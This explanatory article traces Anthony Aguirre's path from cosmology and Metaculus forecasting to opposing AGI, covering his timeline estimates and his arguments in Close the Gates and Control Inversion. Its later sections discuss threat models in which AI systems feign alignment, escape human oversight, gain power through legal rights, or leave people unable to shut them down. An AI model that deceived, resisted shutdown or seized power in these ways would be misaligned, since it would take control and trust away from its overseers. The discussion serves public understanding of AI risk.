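# Anthony Aguirre's path from physics and forecasting to opposing AGI

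## Who is Anthony Aguirre, and why did a cosmologist take up forecasting and AI risk?

Anthony Aguirre (born 1973) is an American theoretical cosmologist who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence. He co-founded FLI in 2014 and the forecasting website Metaculus, where users assign probabilities to future events, in 2015. Since 2023 he has argued against building artificial general intelligence. *Keep The Future Human* (2025), his long essay on the subject, argues for preventing its development and proposes what to build instead.

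Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Aguirre's wording has shifted over the years. When Jacqueline Ronson interviewed him for *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, around 2016, he spoke of AI that could do pretty much all the things humans can do. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best human experts or whole human institutions. Timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who gives 90% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about ninety of them occur, and overconfident if only sixty do.

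### From cosmology to the Future of Life Institute

Aguirre took his doctorate in astronomy at Harvard in 2000 and spent three years at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton before joining the physics department at the University of California, Santa Cruz. His research, as summarized in Closer to Truth's *Anthony Aguirre*, has run from intergalactic dust and galaxy formation to the large-scale structure of inflationary universes. (Inflation is a period of extremely fast expansion that many cosmologists think took place in the early universe. In the "eternal" version it never stops everywhere, and new universes keep forming like bubbles.)

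In 2006 he and the physicist Max Tegmark founded the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which pays for research on basic questions in physics, including long shots that government agencies tend to pass over. Choosing among long shots is a forecasting problem. A contributor speaking for FQXi in Backreaction (2016), a physics blog, gave the example of searching for traces of a collision between our universe and another bubble. Eternal inflation could be true and produce no bubbles, or produce bubbles whose collisions nobody can observe. A funder has to weigh these possibilities before deciding how many years of a graduate student's time to give the search. Aguirre was reasoning about nuclear war in much the same way that winter.

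FLI came out of Aguirre's conversations with Tegmark and a few others about the long-term future. Looking back ten years later, he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in February 2025 that AI had only been starting to work and AGI had looked decades away, so the subject was "pleasantly abstract". He sounded more urgent when he spoke to Ronson at the time. He said that machines as intelligent as people would bring a change on the scale of the invention of agriculture or money, and that he could not tell whether the result would be disaster, utopia or something in between. But AI was one of several worries. Asked for the most undervalued risk, he named authoritarian governments equipped with electronic surveillance, and added that until recently he would have said AI. FLI in those years mostly funded research and brought people together. By his account, it made the first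 grants for technical AI safety research, in 2015, and held conferences where academics and the heads of rival laboratories could still meet and agree.

Aguirre's titles have changed, and not all of his biographies are up to date. Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists him as President and CEO, with Tegmark as chair. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026), a September story on his warning that unchecked development could leave machines running civilization, also calls him CEO. Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre* gives the new title above an old biography that still lists him as Executive Director and as Faggin professor at Santa Cruz. He did call himself executive director when he spoke to Filan. The Faggin chair, in the physics of information, was established with a $500,000 gift from the physicist and inventor Federico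 Faggin. UC Santa Cruz's *Physicist Anthony Aguirre appointed to endowed chair in physics of information* (2016) announced his appointment, and UC Santa Cruz's *Faculty Chairs and Professorships* gives his term as 2016 to 2025. He is now an adjunct professor, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Faculty Directory*.

He is also still board president of FQxI, according to its *Our Team* page. Deger Turan has been chief executive of Metaculus since 2024, according to FAS's *Vehbi Deger Turan*. However, conference biographies such as Silicon Flatirons' *Anthony Aguirre* list Aguirre as its president and 2014 as its founding year.

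### A map of probabilities

Aguirre deliberately started Metaculus alongside FLI. He told Filan that to steer the future, people need some idea of what is likely to happen and what would follow from different choices. They also need to know who is good at predicting.

His account from the time, *Predicting the Future (of Life)* (Aguirre, 2016), is consistent with this. He described his frustration with experts who call a catastrophe unlikely but will not say whether they mean 0.0001%, 1% or 10%. Without a number, nobody can judge how much effort the danger deserves compared with others. He gave Ronson a rule of thumb: if AI is a tenth as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe, it should get about a tenth of the money. The rule is rough, since it assumes that both catastrophes would be equally bad and that a dollar does equal good against either.

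Small probabilities are hard to estimate because many routes can lead to the same event. Aguirre split each route into steps. For one path to a war between NATO and Russia, he asked whether Estonia would see large ethnic Russian protests within five years; whether, if so, NATO would reinforce its troops there; whether ten or more demonstrators would die; and whether, given the troops and the deaths, fighting would break out. Each question is easier to answer than the original one. Multiplying the answers, with each probability conditional on the steps before it, gives the probability of the whole path. If every step had a one-in-three chance, that probability would be one in 81, a little over 1%. Doing this for many paths would produce what he called a probability map of a tiny part of the possible futures, flawed like an ancient map but still better than none.

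Aguirre's probability map would take many contributors, a way to find those who predict well, and a system to combine and correct their predictions. For finding good forecasters, he relied on the Good Judgment Project, part of a forecasting program run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The project's data showed that prediction is a skill people can learn and keep. Metaculus takes its name from the Mentaculus, a fictional probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

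His partners in founding Metaculus were the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, also at Santa Cruz, and Max Wainwright, a former postdoc there. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to November 2015. On December 30 of that year, *Scientific prediction markets* (PAH, 2015), a post on a forum for variable-star observers, pointed amateur astronomers to Metaculus's first questions, including one about new planets in the solar system.

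### How the early site worked

By the summer of 2016 about 1,300 people had registered on Metaculus. Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* describes users reading a yes-or-no question and some background, moving a slider between 0 and 100%, arguing in the comments, and earning points when they turned out to be right. Metaculus involved no money and asked users for a probability directly, unlike a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. Most questions were about science and technology, but some were deliberately odd. Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017) mentions a question on whether Elon Musk would build more kilometers of tunnel than Donald Trump would of border wall.

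Aguirre explained what the site was after in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017). A good prediction, he said, has four marks:

- It is specific. When the time comes, everyone should agree on whether the thing happened.
- It is probabilistic. "I think it will rain" can mean 51% to one listener and 90% to another.
- It is precise, meaning that the probability lies close to 0 or 100%. A forecaster who says 50% to everything is never badly wrong and never tells anybody much.
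- It is well calibrated.

The last two can conflict, because anyone can be precise by sounding certain. Aguirre's 2016 essay gives the example of people who were sure they would win the $1.5 billion Powerball jackpot. Their predictions were very precise (he called this "resolution") but terribly calibrated. Critch, an AI safety researcher who had worked as a stock trader, pointed out on the podcast that calibration is a property of a forecaster or a method, so nobody can judge it from a single forecast. For example, Metaculus users gave Britain a 32% chance of voting to leave the European Union, and it voted to leave. But events with a 32% chance should happen about a third of the time, so only a long record of forecasts can show whether the users' probabilities are trustworthy.

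Users' early predictions were accurate in the middle of the probability scale but overconfident at the top. Science News reported that in a review of more than 2,000 predictions, events that users rated 80% likely happened about eight times in ten. But Aguirre told Ronson that events rated 99% likely happened only 85 or 90% of the time, and in 2017 he said that events rated 95% likely typically happened closer to 80% of the time. He saw no such error at the low end, where events rated 1 or 5% likely happened about that often.

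The site used this in combining forecasts. While a question was open, visitors saw the median, the middle value of all the predictions. Aguirre said the median alone beat almost every individual. Metaculus also calculated a second figure, which gave more weight to users with better track records and corrected for the overconfidence it had measured. It published this figure only after the question closed, so that users would not copy it and lose the independent judgments the method depends on.

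Aguirre said in 2017 that weighting and recalibration could do a lot better than the median, but later results were less impressive. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. For questions that resolved in 2021, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the refined prediction scored 0.107 and the simpler community prediction 0.108. The discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a post on the EA Forum, gives scores of 0.122 and 0.127 across all questions. The community prediction had improved by then because it gave recent forecasts more weight, so the comparison is not quite a test of Aguirre's 2017 claim. Still, the refined prediction was only slightly more accurate, and Metaculus retired it in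 November 2024.

### What the forecasts were good for

Aguirre hoped the forecasts would influence political decisions. A report's claim that automation will take 30% of jobs is easy to dismiss, he told Ronson, because a critic can change the assumptions and get 5%. A forecast from a system with a public record would be harder to dismiss. If nine in ten of its 90% forecasts had come true, an official who heard that a group of workers was 90% likely to lose their jobs for good would have a basis for acting. But Aguirre immediately added that people can make terrible decisions whatever data they have.

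In 2017 Aguirre worried that Metaculus's forecasts might have too much influence. He said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that if Metaculus convinced him superintelligence was probably coming within ten years, he would want to think hard about how governments and companies would react before publicizing it widely.

By February 2025 his view was much less favorable. When Filan asked how useful Metaculus had been to FLI, Aguirre answered "surprisingly little". He said that once a question is carefully defined, "nobody cares" whether the answer is 70% or 80%, because the difference changes almost no decisions.

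A simple calculation, which is not Aguirre's, shows why. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. If the precaution costs a twentieth of the loss, the threshold is 5%, so it is worth taking at either 70% or 80%. A forecast matters when it moves someone's estimate across the threshold. Aguirre pointed out that the gap between 1% and 10% is huge and that people who do not think in probabilities tend to miss it. But he could recall very few cases in which he expected 90% and the Metaculus forecast was 10%.

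*Less Noise, More Truth*, published by Metaculus, maintains that the platform's community prediction is extremely hard to beat consistently, and Aguirre did not dispute the track record. But he had come to value the work done before anyone forecasts: settling which decision is at stake, working out what one would need to know to make it, and turning that into events that either happen or do not. He also still valued keeping track of who predicts well. Metaculus had moved some way in the same direction. In 2021 it began to commission essays built around forecasts, reasoning that a number alone may not give decision-makers what they need.

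He named two exceptions. The first was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus gave war a much higher probability beforehand than most people did, and he believes some people left the country because of the forecast. The second is AGI. He said AI safety researchers take the Metaculus dates seriously, and their plans depend quite a lot on whether the forecast is 2030 or 2035.

Aguirre himself has not connected this verdict with his move into advocacy. In the same interview, he said the level of risk was the reason FLI had changed from a research funder and convener into an organization that takes sides, especially since its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In March 2019 he was still presenting forecasting and catastrophic risk together, on NonProphets' *Metaculus (Anthony Aguirre Interview)* (2019).

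What follows is inference. According to Ronson's summary of his view, Aguirre blamed complacency about AI around 2016 on a lack of credible predictions. If that had been right, a trusted forecast of AGI should have changed what the developers did. By 2025 such a forecast existed and safety researchers were planning around it, but Aguirre told Filan that the companies were in a "rather unsafe race dynamic". He might well have concluded that a lack of good forecasts was no longer the problem. By the arithmetic above, even a very low probability of human extinction justifies acting, so someone who already puts the danger at several percent has little to gain from a finer estimate and more to gain from persuading others to act.

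The evidence does not show that Aguirre turned to advocacy because forecasting had failed him. He gave his verdict on Metaculus almost two years after the pause letter, so it does not show what he thought of the site when FLI wrote the letter. He also said that the forecasts that mattered most to people in AI safety were those about AGI, and these may have pushed him toward advocacy by making the danger look close.

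## When did Aguirre expect AGI, and how did his estimate change?

In January 2015 Aguirre put the chance of AGI at about 1% within ten years and 10% within thirty. By the end of 2023 he was writing that dangerously powerful AI would come "in years, not decades". Between those dates he stopped believing that general intelligence needs almost as much computation as evolution used to produce it.

### The 2015 odds

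Aguirre (2015) gave his early estimates in *The Odds On AI*, a short essay for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. He defined general-purpose AI as a system that can form abstract concepts from experience, reason and plan with them, and act on the results. He argued that we know of only one case of intelligence capable of technology, and that it took millions of generations of creatures interacting in a very rich environment to produce it. He suspected that matching it would take computation "not that much lower" than evolution's. He thought Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would not supply that much for many decades, and that people would still have to know what to do with it.

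He got his odds by multiplying the probability that his analysis was wrong by a probability of AGI closer to AI experts' somewhat higher estimates. He did not state the two factors, but in an invented example where the experts gave AGI a 50% chance within thirty years, he would reach 10% by giving his analysis a 20% chance of being wrong. This works because, if his analysis was right, the chance of AGI in that period was close to zero. His low odds therefore depended on a single argument, and dropping it in this example would raise his estimate fivefold.

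Aguirre expected researchers to build AGI by cobbling together narrow systems for vision, text, symbol manipulation and so on, then adding much better systems for learning and abstraction, which did not exist yet. He was pessimistic about how such a machine would behave, but thought it was probably a long way off.

### From breakthroughs to "years, not decades"

Aguirre's interview with Ronson took place no earlier than January 2016, because he mentions AI winning at Go, and DeepMind announced its program's first win against a professional that month. He said that estimates in the field for when AGI would arrive ranged from 10 or 15 years to 200, with no consensus. He added that most people would once have dismissed the idea that AGI was 15 to 40 years away, but that it was now "not so easily dismissed". He was describing the debate rather than giving his own odds, and his remark is consistent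 with a 10% chance of AGI by 2045.

He had noticed a problem with his 2015 argument, though. Twenty years earlier, people had expected Go, image recognition and driving to each need major conceptual breakthroughs, but he told Ronson that they had mostly needed more data and faster processing. He still thought human-level AI would probably take some breakthroughs, but he concluded that intelligence might be easier to engineer than people had assumed.

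By 2017 he also trusted experts' predictions less. On the Future of Life Institute podcast he said he took expert surveys with "a pretty big grain of salt", because he had seen people on Metaculus who knew a tremendous amount about a subject and were terrible at predicting it. He said that although he knew a lot about black holes, someone who had studied only citation counts would be better at guessing how many citations a black hole paper would get. For technology, he recommended fitting a simple curve to a trend, such as computing power, and extending it.

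He applied that method in *Close the Gates*, which he first posted in November 2023 and revised twice the following year. Aguirre (2024) avoided the term AGI and wrote instead of "superhuman general-purpose AI", meaning systems at least as good as people at nearly all tasks. He thought these could be only a few years away, unless AI development changed course or hit an unexpected roadblock. He believed that systems like OpenAI's GPT-4 could already compete with typical people across many intellectual tasks.

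His main evidence was the results of training larger models. More computation had reliably improved performance on the training task, and a task as simple as predicting the next word had, "somewhat surprisingly", produced competence at seemingly unrelated tasks. Generality came from training one large network on a simple task, which he had not expected in 2015. Many of the abilities he had thought engineers would need to invent appeared in weak form without anyone designing them.

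### Evolution's computation and GPT-4's

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Aguirre estimated that creating human-competitive AI takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the estimated total for GPT-4.

The best-known estimate for evolution is from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She added up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons and got about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Forecasters call such figures biological anchors, and the online textbook *AI Safety 101* covers them as a way to estimate how much computation advanced AI will need. Cotra's figure is 10¹⁶ times GPT-4's total. Even if "not that much lower" allows for a thousandfold reduction, the requirement would still be ten trillion times what OpenAI used.

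Aguirre had also underestimated how fast training runs would grow. In 2017 he suggested that computing power might double three times in five years, which comes to a factor of 64 over a decade. By his own later figure, the largest training runs grew by a factor of 100 million in ten years, doubling every four and a half months. Moore's law covers only improvements in chips, and companies were also buying far more of them.

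But this growth in training compute alone could not have led Aguirre to expect AGI in "years, not decades." If AGI needed 10⁴¹ FLOP, it would take another twenty years for training runs to grow that large from GPT-4's scale, even at the faster pace. It mattered more that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could already do so much.

In a note to *Close the Gates*, Aguirre compared GPT-4 with a single human life instead. Very rough estimates put the brain's capacity at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At the upper figure, a person's brain would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP by age 30, roughly as much computation as GPT-4's training took.

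One likely reason so much of evolution's work was unnecessary is that language models learn from text written by evolved minds, so they start from what evolution produced and do not have to repeat the search. This is an inference, not something Aguirre argued. Critch made a related point on the 2017 podcast about people who expect the first AGI to come from scanning and simulating a whole brain. If that would work in 2090, he said, they need to explain why the partial knowledge available in 2080 would not have been enough. Similarly, evolution was one very wasteful method, so the total work it did is closer to a ceiling on the work needed to build AGI than to an estimate of it.

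### How far did the odds move?

After 2015, Aguirre mostly cited Metaculus for when AGI would arrive. In September 2024 he reported that its users' middle 50% range ran from 2025 to 2031 for a "weak" form of general AI and from 2026 to 2038 for a "strong" form. They also gave an 83% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040. In *Keep The Future Human* (March 2025), he cited the site's forecast of a 25% chance of AGI within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five.

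The 2015 forecast gave a 1% chance by 2025 and 10% by 2045, which works out to about 3% by 2030 if the probability rises in a straight line. The forecast he cited in 2025 gives 50% by 2030, taking the slower end of its range. That is about 15 times the 2015 figure.

That slightly understates the change. The 2015 forecast gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the first ten years. If it had not arrived by 2025, that possibility can be excluded, and the rest of the forecast gives about a 2.3% chance for the next five years, or odds of 43 to 1 against.

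The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the definitions differ. Aguirre's 2015 wording sets no level of performance, while Metaculus questions specify what a system must do. Second, the 50% figure comes from Metaculus users, not Aguirre, though he seems to trust them. In *AI*, a July 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast episode, he told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that nobody knows how accurate the site's AI forecasts will be, but that you will not find more accurate ones elsewhere. He gave Greenberg no date of his own.

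Aguirre's own statements show a large change even without the Metaculus forecasts. In 2023 he wrote that "dangerously powerful" digital intelligences were "years, not decades" away, which presumably means he thought they were more likely than not within twenty years. The 2015 odds imply about a 9% chance of AGI by 2043. On that reading his odds rose at least tenfold, though "dangerously powerful" digital intelligences may not be quite the same thing as AGI.

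### What was still missing?

The 2024 versions of *Close the Gates* include a table of fifteen human abilities that critics had described as weak or absent in AI. For each one, Aguirre gave his personal probabilities for how AI would reach a high human level: by scaling up current methods, by combining them with other known techniques, or only with new or poorly understood ones. These are some of the rows, in percent:

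| Ability | Scaling alone | Known techniques | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting in pursuit of goals) | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Planning | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Reasoning, February 2024 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Reasoning, September 2024 | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Learning and memory | 5 | 75 | 20 |
| Originality, February 2024 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Originality, September 2024 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Sentience | 5 | 10 | 85 |

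The February figures for originality add up to 110, a slip that he corrected in September. He changed the figures for reasoning because his view had changed. In an earlier version, he had written that no AI system could reliably carry out many steps of formal reasoning by itself. He withdrew that statement after OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. He also moved 35 points to known techniques, most of them from scaling.

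In the table, Aguirre forecasts how AI will reach each ability, but he gives no dates and includes no column for abilities it never reaches. Around 2016 he thought human-level AI would probably need breakthroughs, but in the 2024 table he gave new techniques at most 30% for every ability except sentience.

Those numbers still imply a sizable chance that at least one of the fourteen other abilities needed a new technique. That chance would be 92% if the abilities were independent and 30% if they were fully correlated. Aguirre wrote that they are linked, so his estimate was presumably in between, and he may still have expected a breakthrough or two before AI matched people at everything. But he no longer thought that AI had to match people at everything to be dangerous. He noted that a system could do AI research well without having all of these abilities, and that this would dramatically speed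 up development of the rest.

Researchers such as Gary Marcus and François Chollet argue that scaling current methods will not be enough for AGI. Aguirre wrote that even if they are right, this does not rule out combining those methods with others.

Two years later, AI reasoning has developed as he predicted in September 2024. Models trained to reason at length now do original mathematics, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among the year's main evidence on timelines.

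He was mostly right about agency too. In September 2024 he cited a study by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which AI matched competent people on well-defined online tasks that took them up to about 30 minutes. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers achieved this largely by giving language models tools, software wrappers and more reinforcement learning (training by reward), all known techniques in 2024.

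Planning is harder to judge. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes experiments in which AI runs simulated vending machines, organizes live events, and manages a real café and shop, including staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with messy work like this, but they may fail because of poor memory or judgment as much as poor planning. The experiments therefore do not refute Aguirre's row on planning, though they make his 5% for new techniques look rather confident.

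The learning and memory row is the most likely to need revising. Aguirre recognized that models learn during training and within the text they are working on, but that the main systems did not yet use existing methods for continuous learning. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that several researchers have left leading AI companies because they doubt that today's language models can ever learn as people do. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about fifty hours. The fact that these researchers are starting companies doesn't prove them right, but it does show that informed people disagree with Aguirre's 75% for known techniques.

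### Was the 2015 forecast wrong?

The first deadline passed in January 2025. Whether AGI had arrived by then depends on which of Aguirre's definitions applies.

There is a decent case that AGI had arrived by his 2015 definition. The best systems could reason, and with the right software around them they could plan and act. The case is weakest on forming abstract concepts from experience. Aguirre described abstraction as only weakly improving with scale in his September 2024 table, and systems retained little from experience after training. They met most of the definition, but probably not all of it.

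AGI had clearly not arrived by July 2025 under the definition Aguirre now uses. He told Clearer Thinking that he prefers to read the letters as "autonomous general intelligence", a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thought then that AI developers had "kind of solved generality" but had solved autonomy only a little, in very narrow systems.

The forecast's score depends on how AGI is defined. A 1% forecast gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001 if AGI had not arrived, and 0.98, close to the worst possible, if it had. The prediction was not specific enough by Aguirre's own 2017 standard.

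Under the stricter definition of AGI, Aguirre's 1% estimate was right, but he was wrong to expect that limits on computation would keep AGI out of reach for many decades. Ten years later, the forecasters he trusts most gave AGI an even chance of arriving within five years.

Nobody can score the other half of the forecast, a 10% chance by 2045, for a long time, but it already looks much too low. In July 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks AGI could well be more than a decade away, gave Wiblin, an interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a median date of 2038 for AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science. That is a much more demanding standard than Aguirre set in 2015, yet Ord's median date is seven years before 2045.

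## Why did he come to argue that AGI should not be built?

Aguirre expected AGI to go badly long before he opposed building it. In the Edge essay that gave his 2015 odds, he called himself "deeply pessimistic" about what would happen by default. A decade later, in a chapter of Keep the Future Human, he saw good reason to be "profoundly pessimistic" about the current course. But in 2015 he wanted researchers to make AGI safe before it arrived, and by the end of 2023 he wanted companies not to build it.

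### What he wrote in 2015

He thought the first AGI would probably be "insane". Evolution has tested human minds for stability over a very long time, but the first AGIs would have no such history. He guessed that their parts would barely work together, so they were unlikely to do exactly what people wanted. He largely agreed that AGI would lead to superintelligence, but thought progress might stall near the human level until someone built a more stable mind. Even then, a superintelligence could be very effective and still lack common sense.

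He also wrote that, with humanity's future at stake, 99% confidence that things will go well is not enough to stop worrying. He compared AGI with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create black holes and destroy the Earth. Nobody would have built it if there had been a 1% chance of that, but physicists had extremely compelling arguments that it would not happen.

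AGI failed this test on his own figures. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2045 and a "rather high" probability of being insane if it did. If "rather high" means 60%, the chance of an insane AGI within thirty years was 6%. If only one in six insane AGIs would destroy the world, the risk would still be 1%, the level he thought intolerable for the collider. He proposed looking for compelling reasons not to worry and, if there were none, creating some ("let's make our own"), rather than concluding that nobody should build AGI.

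He added that people can't stop "the development of AI generally" and shouldn't try, because it would do many great things. He still favors most AI, so this conflicts less with his later position than it seems to. In July 2025 he told Clearer Thinking that he was a "super fan" of narrow, powerful AI for science, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

Aguirre changed his mind about AGI. In 2015 he wrote about lowering the danger before "we arrive", as if arrival were only a matter of time. In *Keep The Future Human* he calls superintelligence "far from inevitable" and says governments can prevent it. The 2015 essay does not discuss stopping AGI while letting other AI continue, so he may not have considered that option yet.

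### From safety grants to the pause letter

FLI's early grants and conferences followed the 2015 plan and relied on goodwill among the laboratories, which was plentiful at first. By February 2025, Aguirre told Filan, some of the laboratories' heads were "bitter rivals and at some level enemies".

In 2020 he published a paper on "AI loyalty" with Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner. An AI assistant can serve the company that provides it at the expense of the person using it. As Aguirre later summarized the idea in *Close the Gates*, the law could require loyalty to the user, or developers could build assistants that represent the user's interests as a fiduciary would, like a trustee with a legal duty to put the client first. In 2020 he was still trying to improve the AI that companies would build anyway. Three years later he applied the word "loyalty" to a harder problem, whether a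 system more capable than people could be loyal to anyone.

The pause letter of March 2023 called for a halt of at least six months in training models stronger than GPT-4. Aguirre told Filan that FLI's earlier strong positions, on autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons, were "less directly contrary to the aims of the major companies". Having to stop training its next model would disrupt much more of an AI company's business than a ban on autonomous weapons would.

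That November he went much further than a six-month pause, which would end on a set date whatever anyone had learned by then. In *Close the Gates* his answer to superhuman general-purpose AI was "Not now, perhaps not ever". He wanted companies to stop the largest training runs indefinitely, though an international agency could raise the limit once it judged this safe, and he suggested provable guarantees as the standard. When he spoke to Filan, he similarly described the pause as lasting until the world has a much better system for managing the risks.

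He admitted that nobody knows how far AI can advance before people lose control for good. That point might come with the next generation of models or the one after. He wanted to stop early because stopping would get harder as systems became more powerful and the race more intense. He also distrusted the idea of building a system first and then deciding whether it is safe, because a company that has spent a fortune on a model will be under enormous pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it.

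### Four ways to lose control

*Close the Gates* gives four reasons to expect that people will lose control of superhuman AI. Aguirre raises one problem, supposes that somebody has solved it, and then explains why people would still lose control.

He begins with alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. A system has to be competent, understand what people want, and do it. Understanding is difficult because people's wishes are vague and often conflict. Making the system care about those wishes is even harder. Developers can train it to say the right things without making it care, just as a psychopath can know right from wrong and behave well only when it is useful. Aguirre wrote that nobody has a method, "even in theory", for making an AI system reliably care about what people care about.

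A benevolent system would refuse harmful orders, as language models already do. People are not always benevolent, so no system can be both completely obedient and completely benevolent. Aguirre argued that if a superhuman system does what it believes is good for people against their wishes, people do not control it.

Even if the system is loyal, people will hand decisions over to it because it is faster, cheaper or better than they are, or because they are lazy. In a competitive market they will feel they have to. At present they can easily take the work back. But a company or an army that has given its strategy to a system whose reasoning nobody can reproduce would find reclaiming it "very, very difficult", even without competitive pressure.

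Last, he supposes that developers get what they hope for, one perfectly loyal system, well ahead of every competitor, with its operators meaningfully in control. If either the United States or China had such a system, the other would see it as a threat to its existence. The American government might feel the same about a system that belonged to an American company. Any government that felt threatened would have strong reasons to seize or destroy the system. Aguirre expected this to end in a ruined world, in several hostile powers with such systems or competing to get one, or in one group ruling the rest.

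He concluded that human control could not last while competition continued, because competition leads people to delegate control. One group could end the competition by taking power, but he thought an attempt would probably lead to war. Otherwise the rivals would have to create a lasting shared institution to hold the technology, and he saw no sign of one.

The conflict between obedience and benevolence is the weakest of the four reasons, because people can control a system that does not obey every order. If a model refuses to help make a chemical weapon but lets its operators correct it and shut it down, they still control it in the way that matters most. Aguirre noted that even a rogue system might be a relatively minor problem if people could still turn it off.

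Delegation is a stronger reason, because it doesn't require AI to be hostile and extends something people already do. The argument about rival powers depends on how governments behave. The United States and the Soviet Union each watched the other build a nuclear arsenal without attacking. Aguirre's long-term remedy is an international agreement like those on nuclear weapons, so he too must believe that rivals can sometimes restrain themselves. Rivals may find it easier to agree that nobody will build a system than to agree on who should hold it, and his plan depends on this.

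Aguirre's reasons for worry had shifted since 2015. He had feared a malfunctioning mind then, but three of the four problems in *Close the Gates* would remain even if alignment succeeded. He was also more positive about existing systems. In a note he wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, was "working surprisingly well". He thought language models had enough common sense to avoid foolish moral mistakes. He called this a "sweet spot" because the models could understand what people wanted but were not smart enough to plan elaborate deceptions.

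### *Control Inversion*

In late 2025 Aguirre developed the argument in a paper, *Control Inversion*, where he argues that superintelligent agents would take power away from the people who build them instead of giving them more. He defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. This definition is more useful than one that requires complete obedience, since a system can refuse an order and still meet all five conditions.

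He argues that this kind of control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, partly because it pits people against something faster and more strategic than they are. He expects whatever constraints people start with to fail.

Speed would also make even a willing system hard to control. He asked Clearer Thinking's listeners to imagine an assistant that thinks and works a thousand times faster than them. They tell it to invent a fusion reactor, and it needs to know whether they want 10 gigawatts or 100. If they take an hour to answer, that is equivalent to a six-week wait for the assistant, so it will probably start making such decisions itself. With a superintelligence, he said, the relationship would be like "a fern controlling General Motors".

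*Control Inversion* also changes the argument about the race. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre granted for the sake of argument that the winner might control its system, which gave rivals good reason to fear the winner. *Control Inversion* argues that even the winner would lose control. A government that believed this would have no reason to race, even if it cared only about its own power. But a government that thinks it can control superintelligence still has a reason to build it, and its rivals still have a reason to be afraid.

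He has become more confident that people could not control superintelligence. In *Close the Gates* he called the technical control problem "possibly unsolvable". He told Filan that ten kindergartners could not control a chief executive they had brought in to help them, but that nobody knows whether controlling superintelligence is impossible in the same way. By July 2025 he believed that people would not be able to control it. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that *Control Inversion* points toward some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

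*Control Inversion* is about superintelligence, but Aguirre also opposes AGI. A system only as capable as a very good human expert might be controllable. To extend the paper's argument to AGI, he needs the claim that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence. *Keep The Future Human* makes that claim, arguing that once AI can do AI research as well as people can, runaway progress will likely follow. Someone who expects a long gap between AGI and superintelligence could accept everything in *Control Inversion* and still want to build AGI.

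### Rights for AI

On December 2, 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, a podcast episode with Aguirre. The same day, the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel announced *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a paper he and Aguirre had written together. The paper considers two ways AI could become a legal person. AI could have rights because of what it is, as people do, or because giving it rights is convenient, as with corporations.

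They tie the first kind of personhood to consciousness, and in particular to a single subject that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They argue that even if these systems are conscious, their consciousness is not the right kind for personhood, partly because so many copies run at once.

*Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) raises practical concerns about giving AI systems corporate-style rights. According to Hoel, Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent, which would inherit rights that companies have won over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. If AI systems could vote, copies of them would soon outnumber human voters. Hoel also expects some systems to use almost any right they have to argue for more. The paper recommends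 keeping AI under human control, registering AI systems, and building them with minimal capacity for consciousness so that denying them rights would wrong nobody.

Hoel's claim that AI rights inherently mean loss of control, because rights exist to give freedom from control, is too strong, since courts can imprison people who have rights. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even if US law recognized some future AI as a person with a right to go on existing, it could still require an off-switch. They say permanent deletion might be a legal problem, but a reversible suspension that saved the system's weights and state would be lawful in almost every case relevant to safety. They take no position on whether anyone should build such systems, and offer their proposal as a fallback in case a ban fails.

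Alexander and Simon's argument is stronger on shutdown than on political and economic power. Suspending a system does not undo the votes it has cast or the money it has spent on a campaign, and a system with money and political allies is harder to suspend. So they may be right about the off-switch while Aguirre is right to worry about property and elections.

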